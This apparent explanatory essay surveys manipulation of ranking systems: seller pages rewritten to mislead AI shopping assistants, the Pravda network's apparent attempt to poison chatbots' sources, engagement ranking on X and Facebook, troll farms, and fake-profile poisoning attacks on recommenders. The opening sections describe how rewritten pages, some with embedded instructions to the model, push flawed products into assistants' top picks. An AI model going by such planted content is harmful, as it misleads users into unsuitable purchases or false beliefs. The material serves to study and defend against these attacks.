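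The study doesn't support that conclusion. It didn't compare clients with similar brands that bought no articles, and some clients may have had enough genuine coverage to appear anyway. Clients who published more did not appear more often, either among these 14 or in a separate test of 40 others. The product category seemed to matter much more. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four others, including cat food. Even the gap between clients and leaders is not statistically significant after accounting for the small number of questions.

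In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it and 15% of the time when they cited no such page. The pages may have influenced the answers, but a popular brand would tend to appear in both even without paid articles. The assistants didn't repeat everything the network wanted. When asked whether a stock-advice firm that the network defended was reliable, they mentioned the firm's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers.

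### Changing one page at a time

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by rewriting one page and leaving everything else unchanged. The experiment used 600 shopping requests for products such as baby monitors, office chairs and transcription software, each with a shortlist of products and a set of web pages about them. For each request, the researchers picked three products that weren't the best match and, for one product at a time, rewrote one page controlled by the seller.

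The researchers used 22 kinds of rewrite. Some changed the content, for example by omitting a drawback or claiming that a transcription tool's cheapest plan included single sign-on when it didn't. Others disguised the seller's page as an independent buyer's guide, or repeated words from the question under prominent headings. As a control, the researchers wrote a truthful page about the same product, including the drawback, in the same ten-line format. An increase over this control can't come from the format or from the product having another page.

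Google's Gemma 4 31B put the flawed product in its top three 3.4% of the time with the truthful page, and an average of 79.6% of the time with the eight rewrites designed to resemble realistic sales pages. The largest increase was on Devstral Small 2, from 12.7% to 95.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most resistant of the four models, went from 4.6% to 72.6%. DeepSeek's first recommendation violated one of the user's stated requirements 73.4% of the time, up from 23.0%.

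Some of the rewrites included instructions to the model, which is a different kind of attack. But instructions weren't necessary. One of the strongest rewrites, a comparison note that left out a drawback and added vague evidence, put the flawed product in Gemma's top three 84.0% of the time.

Gemma's top three still usually included at least one of the best matches (67.9% of the time under the realistic rewrites, compared with 71.2% under the control). A user who compared all three recommendations might still choose well, but one who bought the first would often get something unsuitable.

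Wen and colleagues also tested several defenses. The most effective one had the model list the evidence for and against each product before ranking them. It cut the flawed product's appearances in the top three from 78.3% to 39.1% on Qwen3.6-27B, but only from 90.9% to 73.2% on Devstral. Asking the model to justify its recommendations with citations made the results slightly worse on both models, perhaps because the model can easily cite a misleading page.

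All these numbers measure how easily a seller's rewritten page can mislead an assistant that has already found it. A GEO vendor also has to get the assistant to find the page.

### Whether the gains survive on the live web

Kong and colleagues put rewritten pages on a public website and tested current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product for each, with the same specifications and nearly the same price. They kept the original description and reviews for one version and rewrote those of the other five, using a different GEO method for each. If the text made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

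CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text in response to a model's rankings, produced the top-ranked version for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. The original text ranked first for at most 10% of brands on any of the three. The ChatGPT figure somewhat overstates CORE's advantage, because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve CORE's losing entries before the final test.

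The advantage was much less dependable for any particular brand. Any two of the three assistants agreed on the best version for only 49% to 66% of brands. When all versions had the same price, Gemini ranked CORE's version first for 82.5% of brands if the links were in random order, but for less than 30% in either of two fixed orders. Claude, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often preferred the original.

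Inventing facts helped less than one might expect. One method gave all 80 descriptions statistics that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". It came first for only 5% to 11% of brands on the three assistants, although its average rank was better than the original's.

The researchers gave the assistants the addresses of the pages, so they didn't test whether an assistant would find them. The six versions also competed only with each other. A real seller would have to get onto the shortlist and then compete with better-known products, so the practical gain from GEO is probably smaller than these results suggest. The results do show that when pages describe the same product, current assistants can still prefer one because of its wording.

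### When every page adapts

If GEO works, competitors will copy it. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what might happen next. The simulation used 20 queries in each of six areas, including retail, news and debate, with five to ten documents per query. In each of 20 rounds, a language model ranked the documents. A simple statistical model then compared the winners with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length and number of citations, and identified the five that best distinguished them. Another language model, instructed to preserve the facts, then rewrote a random selection of the losing documents to resemble the winners on those features.

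The ranking model did not change, but resemblance to the winners became a worse guide to quality. The researchers measured this with the rank correlation between resemblance and quality, which is 1 when the two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A separate language model scored quality, and its judgments agreed moderately well with those of human annotators. The correlation fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068. For general web documents, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

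Rewriting by itself probably wasn't what caused the drop in correlation. The researchers repeated the simulation in three areas, using randomly chosen targets instead of the winners' features. The correlation barely changed in two areas and fell by 0.036 in news, compared with 0.104 when documents copied the winners.

The decline is small, and the correlations were weak to begin with. The documents did not generally get worse, and in retail they improved. But the simulation illustrates how a ranker that operators test on today's pages may perform differently once publishers adapt to it. The simulated publishers were only pursuing the reward, like the cobra breeders in Manheim and Garrabrant's example, and were not trying to deceive anyone.

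### The Pravda network

Content aimed at assistants can also be political. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. The network is now usually called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The model's developers removed the network's sites from the training data.

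The sites republish material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of publishing original stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). They also have few readers. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of them gets fewer than a thousand visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots rather than people, and warned of "LLM grooming".

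Grooming could work in two ways. Developers might include the articles in a model's training data, and the model would then repeat the claims without searching. Or an assistant might find the articles when it searches for an answer, as in the Apollo-9 case.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had relied on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating the false claims even though they flagged them as disinformation.

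Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Britain and Switzerland and collecting 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, while 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those cast doubt on the claim. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reputable outlets had not covered. They concluded that data voids explained the citations better than grooming did. An informal check by an Australian university, UTS (2025), found no Pravda citations.

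The reply makes a convincing case that ordinary users would rarely see this material, since a person would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the assistant would have to accept what it found. Thirteen English prompts on one day can't establish much more than that, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies.

The contrast between data voids and manipulation is less convincing. A propagandist can exploit a void deliberately, and a network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many small subjects. Citations confined to narrow questions are evidence against the idea that the network has changed models' answers in general, but we would also expect them if the network were filling voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void artificially. Lawfare attributes some failures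 to false stories that spread widely enough to reach assistants by accident, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the assistants.

Alyukov and colleagues recommend filling the voids with reliable articles, which would help in either case. Assistants could also do more with the sources they already have. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claims treated it as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

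## Social media feeds: content made to provoke engagement

Unlike a search engine or an AI assistant, a social media feed picks posts without a question from the user, so its operator has to predict what each user will respond to. *Engagement ranking* means ordering posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, react, comment, share or keep watching.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that almost every platform uses engagement as its proxy because every post produces immediate data on it. Jeff Horwitz told the BBC that Facebook built its feed to maximize the time people spent, the amount they posted and ultimately the number of ads they saw (Rijo, 2026, *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*).

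### How a feed scores a post

Written out, the weighted sum in TikTok's leaked document is:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The *New York Times*, which obtained the document in 2021, didn't define the equation's terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P and E as the predictions and V as the weights. Gizmodo Australia reported that the document calls the equation "highly simplified".

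In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) released much more of the code for its "For You" feed, including the weight on each signal (Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes the announcement). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers had found a January release of little use for understanding how X works. X changes the weights often. The table combines figures from Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) with figures that Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* takes from a release after November 24, 2026. The weights for reposts and ordinary replies are from August.

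| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying to an original post by a mutual follower | 20 |
| Replying to anyone else | 5 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.708 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. After the August release, many users misread the weights as points for each action. They concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since the weights at the time were −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. Reports are so rare that they would barely affect the score without a very large weight.

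X then adjusts the total score. For example, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, and reduces it for repeated posts by the same person. Several commenters on Slashdot pointed out that outsiders can't confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes.

### Why an insult can outrank advice

Suppose X can show a user one of two posts. One explains how to appeal a parking fine, and the other calls everyone who drives to work selfish. The model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like the advice and a 0.5% chance of a reply. For the insult, it predicts a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. Counting only likes and ordinary replies, the scores are:

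- advice: 0.10 × 0.708 + 0.005 × 5 ≈ 0.096
- insult: 0.03 × 0.708 + 0.04 × 5 ≈ 0.221

The insult scores more than twice as high as the advice, although the user is over three times as likely to like the advice. If replies had the same weight as likes, the advice would score higher. The formula gives angry and grateful replies the same weight.

Negative signals can reverse the order. The insult leads by about 0.125, and it would lose that lead if it made the user just over 0.2 percentage points more likely to press "not interested". A divisive post therefore does best among people who are more inclined to argue with it than to dismiss it.

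X has reduced the advantage a post gets from replies. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. An ordinary reply now counts about seven times as much as a like. In November 2026 X also introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies don't count for a post labeled as reply bait. Mick couldn't confirm that this was in force, because one of the switches for it isn't in the public code.

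### Facebook's change in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. The company also had a business reason for the change, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and employees feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported this using internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

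Facebook called its new metric *meaningful social interactions* (MSI). A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change did much of what the company wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

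Publishers noticed what the new formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook about a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while the company's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so it had an obvious reason to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists reached similar conclusions, finding that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

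One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this effect for civic and health posts, after tests showed that the change limited false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

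### The angry reaction

Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, before the MSI change. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, found that Facebook gave all five emoji this weight because reacting took more effort than liking. An employee warned that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg told a user that people could click "angry" to show they disliked something, but clicking it would make Facebook show them more of it.

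In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on civic misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. Angry reactions were rare overall, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes, according to a 2020 document. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did, but they could still have a large effect on the posts that attracted them.

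Facebook corrected the weights slowly. In 2018 it cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four times that of a like. In 2019 employees proposed giving different weights to different emotions, but the company decided against it at the last minute. In 2020 it cut the weight of all emoji reactions to one and a half times that of a like. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to twice the weight of a like.

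After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. This is some of the best evidence that a ranking weight can promote harmful posts, because the company changed the weight and measured the result. However, Facebook adjusted other signals around the same time, so the angry reaction may not account for the whole effect.

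One of those signals was the single-character comment. A comment of just "." had been worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Facebook stopped counting them. Single-character comments had poor strategy-robustness because anyone could post them with almost no effort, while the angry reaction had poor value-faithfulness because real people used it on posts they disliked.

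Facebook's scoring system could also make its penalties for harmful posts ineffective. One way Facebook demoted these posts was to halve their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that some reached a billion. A post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

### Parties that went negative

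In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but admitted that "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. According to internal documents quoted by Milli and colleagues, parties in the EU also felt the change was leading them into more extreme policy positions.

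The parties' complaints match what Facebook's researchers saw in other data. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* reports that a 2018 internal analysis of 14 publishers found that links got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments. The complaints are still the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become nastier may prefer to blame Facebook, though it has little to gain by telling Facebook that it attacks people more than it used to. The change also made it harder for parties to reach their supporters through ordinary page posts, so attacks probably became both more rewarding and more necessary.

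Like the cobra breeders, the parties were responding to a reward. Troll farms and propagandists used the same rewards while hiding who they were.

### Troll farms and the people who never followed them

In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, finished a report on *troll farms*, which are professional groups that post provocative material in a coordinated way. About 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences were being run from Kosovo and Macedonia. MIT Technology Review's *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook* made the report public in 2021, and the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Facebook’s fake, troll-farm Christians* (2021) reproduces its main figures:

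| Troll-farm pages aimed at | US users reached per month | Share who had never followed any of the pages |
|---|---|---|
| All audiences | 140 million | 75% |
| Christians | 75 million | 95% |
| Women | 60 million | 90% |
| Black Americans | 30 million | 85% |
| Native Americans | 400,000 | 90% |

Walmart's page, which had the next largest American audience, reached 100 million Americans. The 15 most popular pages aimed at Christian Americans all belonged to troll farms.

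Most of the operators wanted money and posted whatever got engagement. Facebook didn't penalize copied posts, and a post that had gone viral once would probably do so again, so a farm could republish successful posts from real Black or Christian pages instead of writing its own.

The pages misrepresented who ran them, but the figures suggest that they reached most users because Facebook showed their posts to people who didn't follow them. Only about 35 million of the 140 million users reached followed any of the pages. Some of the other 105 million saw posts because their friends had commented on or shared them, not because the ranking had recommended them, though the ranking still decided how prominently those posts appeared. "Reached" is also a weak measure, because it includes people who scrolled past a single post.

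### AI-made pictures for money

With image generators, page operators no longer even need to copy existing content. In 2024 Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The images included sick children, elaborate wood carvings and versions of Jesus made of shrimp, and they drew hundreds of millions of engagements. One was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views.

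Some of the pages led users to scams or to websites full of ads. Others earned money from Facebook itself. Jason Koebler of 404 Media reported in 2024 that people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines were making such images for Facebook's bonus program, which paid creators according to how well their posts performed. One creator received $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves.

Recommendation was important here too. DiResta and Goldstein cite Facebook figures showing that posts from sources users weren't connected to rose from 8% of feed views in 2021 to 24% in 2023. They also found stolen pages and signs of coordination. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the engagement came from fake accounts, so it isn't clear how many of the accounts praising the wood carvings belonged to real people. In July 2025, nearly six years after Allen identified the problem, Meta announced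 that it would reduce the distribution of accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Facebook was the main source of online news in the country, and posts calling the Rohingya dogs or invaders had circulated on it for years.

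Much of the propaganda was organized. Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on a secret military operation on Facebook. They built audiences with pages about pop stars and other entertainment, then used those pages and fake accounts to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In August 2018 Facebook removed accounts and pages with almost 12 million followers, including those of the army's commander. With that many followers, the army could have reached a large audience even through a chronological feed.

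Others provoked engagement for money. Facebook had a program that paid publishers for ads shown in articles that opened inside its app. After Facebook introduced the program in Myanmar, clickbait writers there could earn ten times the average salary by attracting engagement.

Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's ranking had actively amplified the hatred. It cited a 2019 internal document in which employees attributed much of the harmful speech on the platform to virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement. According to another document, more than 70% of the views of a video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had already banned, came from automatic suggestions after other videos.

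That percentage shows what recommendation could do, but it concerns a video in 2020. The MSI formula can't explain the violence of 2017 either, because Facebook didn't introduce it until January 2018. Facebook was using an earlier version of engagement ranking in 2017, but no published data show how much of the propaganda's audience came from it. United Nations investigators complained in 2018 that Facebook could not give them figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Kissane points out in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* that the company must have estimates of how much harmful content it hosts, since it has to sample and label posts to train its moderation software. It is plausible that ranking played a role, but that role is poorly measured and is now at issue in lawsuits by Rohingya refugees.

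### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6.

Two days earlier the president had declassified intelligence documents on the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of these accounts dated from 2016 and had done little until then. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. In a separate campaign, paid influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters supplied Georgescu's name. Romanian journalists later traced the money for that campaign to the National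 Liberal Party, which had its own candidate and said somebody had diverted its message.

Paid promotion and fake accounts therefore helped Georgescu considerably, but they depended on the ranking to turn bought likes and comments into a real audience. TikTok later reported removing more than 27,000 accounts that used purchased engagement to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. The authorities also said that Georgescu's videos lacked the election labels that limited the spread of other candidates' videos. TikTok denied favoring him. It has not published a breakdown of where his views came from, so outsiders can't tell how many he would have had without the fake engagement. The European Commission is examining TikTok's conduct.

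It is also unclear how many votes the campaign changed. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and noted that the effect of an online campaign is hard to prove. When Romania held the first round again in May 2025, George Simion, a far-right candidate who had Georgescu's support, won 41% of the vote but went on to lose the runoff. Fake accounts may have made Georgescu visible, but a large share of voters clearly wanted a candidate like him.

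### Does ranking amplify divisive posts?

Audits of Twitter and X suggest that engagement ranking favors angry and hostile political tweets. In February 2023, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and others compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's choices to the political tweets in the chronological feed.

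A 2026 audit led by Ziv Epstein compared posts with users' values instead of examining the posts' tone. The researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their "For You" and "Following" feeds on the same scale, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's values. Bonk reports in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) that the effect fell disproportionately on Democrats.

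A feed that includes strangers might clash with users' values more often regardless of how it ranked posts, because people choose whom to follow. But the study also found that users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, as one would expect if engagement ranking were responsible.

The evidence from Facebook is more mixed. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed. Compared with users who kept the normal feed, these users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Ranking by engagement had promoted uncivil content, while Facebook's other ranking rules had held back untrustworthy sources.

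### Does it change what people think?

The same experiment, which Guess and colleagues published in 2023, included more than 20,000 users on each platform. The chronological feed considerably reduced the time they spent on the platforms but had no detectable effect on polarization or political knowledge. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes again didn't measurably change.

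Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study. The control group therefore had an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. The objection matters most for the finding on untrustworthy sources. It is less clear that it could explain why the study found no effect on attitudes.

A more targeted experiment did find an effect. During the 2024 American campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension. For ten days, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds, without X's help. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compared this to about three years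 of change in American polarization. The effect is still small, and the experiment didn't establish how long it lasts.

In the largest test on X, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning on the algorithm shifted users' opinions on current political issues toward conservative positions, and the shift persisted after they returned to the chronological feed (Nature Asia, 2026). Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had almost no effect. The algorithm had shown more posts by conservative activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. Users began to follow some of those activists, whose posts then kept appearing in their chronological feeds. The experiment did not find that the algorithm made people more hostile toward the other party.

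This may explain the null results from 2020. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, and by then it might already have influenced whom they followed and what they believed. This explanation is speculative because the two experiments studied different algorithms on different platforms. X has also replaced its ranking model since 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

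All of these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's unchanged. The Polish party in Facebook's report would have kept making 80% of its posts negative during such a study, because the rest of its audience still had the ordinary feed. Participants with a chronological feed would have seen those posts too. To measure how ranking affects what parties and publishers produce, an operator would have to change the weights for a whole country or language and see how posts there changed.

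## Recommenders that learn from behavior: fake users and false feedback

X's software learns from what users did with earlier posts to predict whether someone will reply to a new one. Film, shopping and music recommenders learn in much the same way. Because users supply the training data, an adversary can change what other people see just by opening accounts and behaving misleadingly.

### How collaborative filtering works

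*Collaborative filtering* predicts how much a person will like something from the opinions of people with similar tastes. To predict your rating of a film, the classic version finds the users who have rated it and whose other ratings agree most with yours. It then averages their ratings of the film, giving closer matches more weight. Real versions also adjust for people who rate everything generously.

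Suppose your 20 nearest neighbors count equally and all rate a film 2 out of 5. The predicted rating is 2.0. If fake profiles replace five of them and rate the film 5, the prediction becomes

(15 × 2 + 5 × 5)/20 = 2.75

With fifteen fakes it would be 4.25. Obscure films are the easiest to promote this way because few real users have rated them, so the fakes have little competition for the 20 places.

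A fake user who rated only the target film would have nothing in common with you, so it wouldn't become your neighbor. The attacker therefore has to give each fake user a believable set of other ratings.

### Shilling attacks

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested how well this works. They used almost a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site that their research group runs. They added 25 to 100 fake users, at most 1.3% of the total, and tried to promote 22 films at once.

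In the more successful version, the fake users rated all the other films close to their average ratings, which MovieLens publishes. With 100 fake users, the 22 films took up about 11 of the top 40 places in the average user's recommendations, up from about half a place before the attack.

The attack had much less effect on an *item-based* recommender, which looks for films with similar patterns of ratings instead of people with similar tastes. Even after the strongest attack, the 22 films together held less than one of the 40 places. Attempts to make the films appear less often worked about equally well on both systems, cutting their appearances by 75% and 71%.

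The attacks barely changed the usual measure of a recommender's accuracy, the average error in its predicted ratings. This error rose by at most 0.023 points on the five-point scale because the fake users had little effect on predictions for the other 3,382 films. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss such an attack. But the fake users were conspicuous because each had rated all 3,404 films, and Lam and Riedl made no attempt to hide them.

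Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, sorted fake profiles by how they rate everything other than the target:

| Profile | Ratings of other items | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Match those of real users | The exact distribution of ratings |
| Random | Vary around the average for the whole site | The site's overall average and spread |
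| Average | Vary around each item's own average | Every item's average |
| Consistency | Match the target's rating on items the intended audience likes, and differ from it elsewhere | What the audience likes |
| Segmented | Designed to put the target ahead of its direct competitors | The competitors and their audience |

The consistency profile is designed to attack item-based recommenders. An attacker chooses all of a fake user's ratings but can only add to the real ratings a film already has. The fake users therefore have to make the target film's pattern of ratings resemble that of a film people already like.

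Segmented attacks are difficult because the fake users must resemble the audience they target. If an author creates fake users who love her romance novel and hate all the competing ones, they won't resemble the readers she wants to reach, because real romance readers like some of those books.

### Fake users designed by software

Lam and Riedl wrote simple rules for their fake users, whereas Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, used software to design theirs. They trained a neural network to produce rating profiles that looked like those of real MovieLens users. A second program then repeatedly made small changes to the fake profiles, retrained the recommender, and checked whether the changes had helped the attack.

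The attack used 64 fake users, about 6% of all users in one dataset and 1% in another. In one test, the goal was to remove a user's top recommendation from that user's top ten, and the attack succeeded for 53 of 55 users. The researchers optimized a separate set of fake users for each person, which makes the result less alarming.

Lowering a film's predicted rating for everyone was much harder. Attacks meant to reduce the average by one point succeeded for six of 29 films, and for another six the average didn't fall at all. The fake users tended to lower the predictions for some users and raise them for others. Targeting the user with the highest predicted rating worked better, and it also lowered the predictions for other likely fans. That would probably be enough for an attacker who wants to hurt a competitor's sales.

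Newer recommenders often use the order of a person's choices to predict the next one. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on two of these recommenders, using Amazon data on beauty products, sports equipment and toys. The imagined attacker sees 10% of the real interactions, such as public reviews, and trains a substitute recommender on them. The attacker uses this substitute to generate varied, plausible shopping histories that include the product being promoted, then adds them to the site through fake accounts equal in number to 1% of the real users.

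Without an attack, the target, an unpopular product, appeared in almost no users' top ten recommendations. The strongest version of the attack put it in between 3% and 6% of users' top tens. On one recommender for sports equipment, the target appeared in 5.9% of the lists, while the product the user chose next appeared in only 3.6%. That second figure, which measures the recommender's accuracy, was 3.7% before the attack, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect anything.

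Crude fake users, which combined the target with random products, no longer worked and put the target in fewer than 0.1% of lists. Attackers seem to need more skill against sequence-based recommenders than they did against the 2004 systems, though the studies used different data and measures.

### How realistic the experiments are

All three studies ran on stored data, and nobody tried to find and remove the fakes. Christakopoulou and Banerjee also assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the recommender works and can retrain a copy at will. Zhao and colleagues' attacker is more plausible, since anyone can read public reviews.

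It isn't clear how these numbers would scale to larger platforms. One percent of the users in the beauty data is about 220 accounts, but on a platform with 100 million users it is a million. An attacker might need a much smaller share there, because an obscure product has few real buyers on a large platform too. Large platforms also combine ratings with other signals, and some count only verified purchases.

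Real attackers have advantages that the studies leave out. They can keep trying for years, and they can hire people, who are harder to detect than software. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites research that put the price of engagement from 100 real users at between $0.80 and $3. The studies are good evidence that a small minority can control what an undefended recommender promotes, but much weaker evidence of how often attackers succeed on Amazon.

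### How a short burst can last

None of the three studies let real users respond to the altered recommendations. In practice, people would click on some of them, and the recommender would learn from those clicks. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which what a system shows people produces the data it uses to decide what to show next.

The loop can preserve an attack. In a simple example, a music app makes 10,000 recommendations a day and divides them between two equally good songs in proportion to their likes. Each song has 100 likes, and 2% of the people who see either song like it. Someone then buys 300 fake likes for the second song, bringing its total to 400. That song then gets 80% of the recommendations and therefore 160 of the 200 new likes each day.

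After ten days the first song has 500 likes and the second has 2,000. The operator discovers the fraud and deletes all 300 fake likes. The second song still has 1,700 likes, all from real people, so it gets 77% of the recommendations. If the operator had deleted the fakes before they affected any recommendations, the songs would have stayed level.

The example depends on the app counting total likes. If it divided likes by the number of people who saw each song, both songs would score 2% and the advantage would disappear once the fakes were gone. But some advantage may remain if recommendations influence opinions. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their own ratings toward the rating the system predicted, even when the prediction was inaccurate. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds, but the recommender would learn from the ratings either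 way.

Few studies have measured how long real attacks last this way. The experiment on X described earlier suggests that an algorithm's influence can persist even without fake accounts, because users who followed activists they had found through the algorithm kept seeing their posts after switching to a chronological feed.

### Streaming fraud

Fake plays can earn money even if no real person hears the song. Music services generally pool a percentage of their revenue and divide it among rights holders in proportion to streams.

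Suppose the pool is $1,000,000 and honest listeners play songs 100 million times, so each stream earns one cent. A fraudster then adds a million fake streams. There are now 101 million streams, and the fraudster collects 1/101 of the pool, or about $9,900. All of it comes from honest artists, but an artist with a million real streams loses only about $99 and probably wouldn't notice.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did this for about seven years. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, he had as many as 10,000 fake accounts at a time on services such as Spotify and Apple Music. In 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play 636 songs a day, or 661,440 streams in total. At half a cent per stream, that came to more than $1.2 million a year. Each account would have earned about $95 a month, many times the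 price of a subscription.

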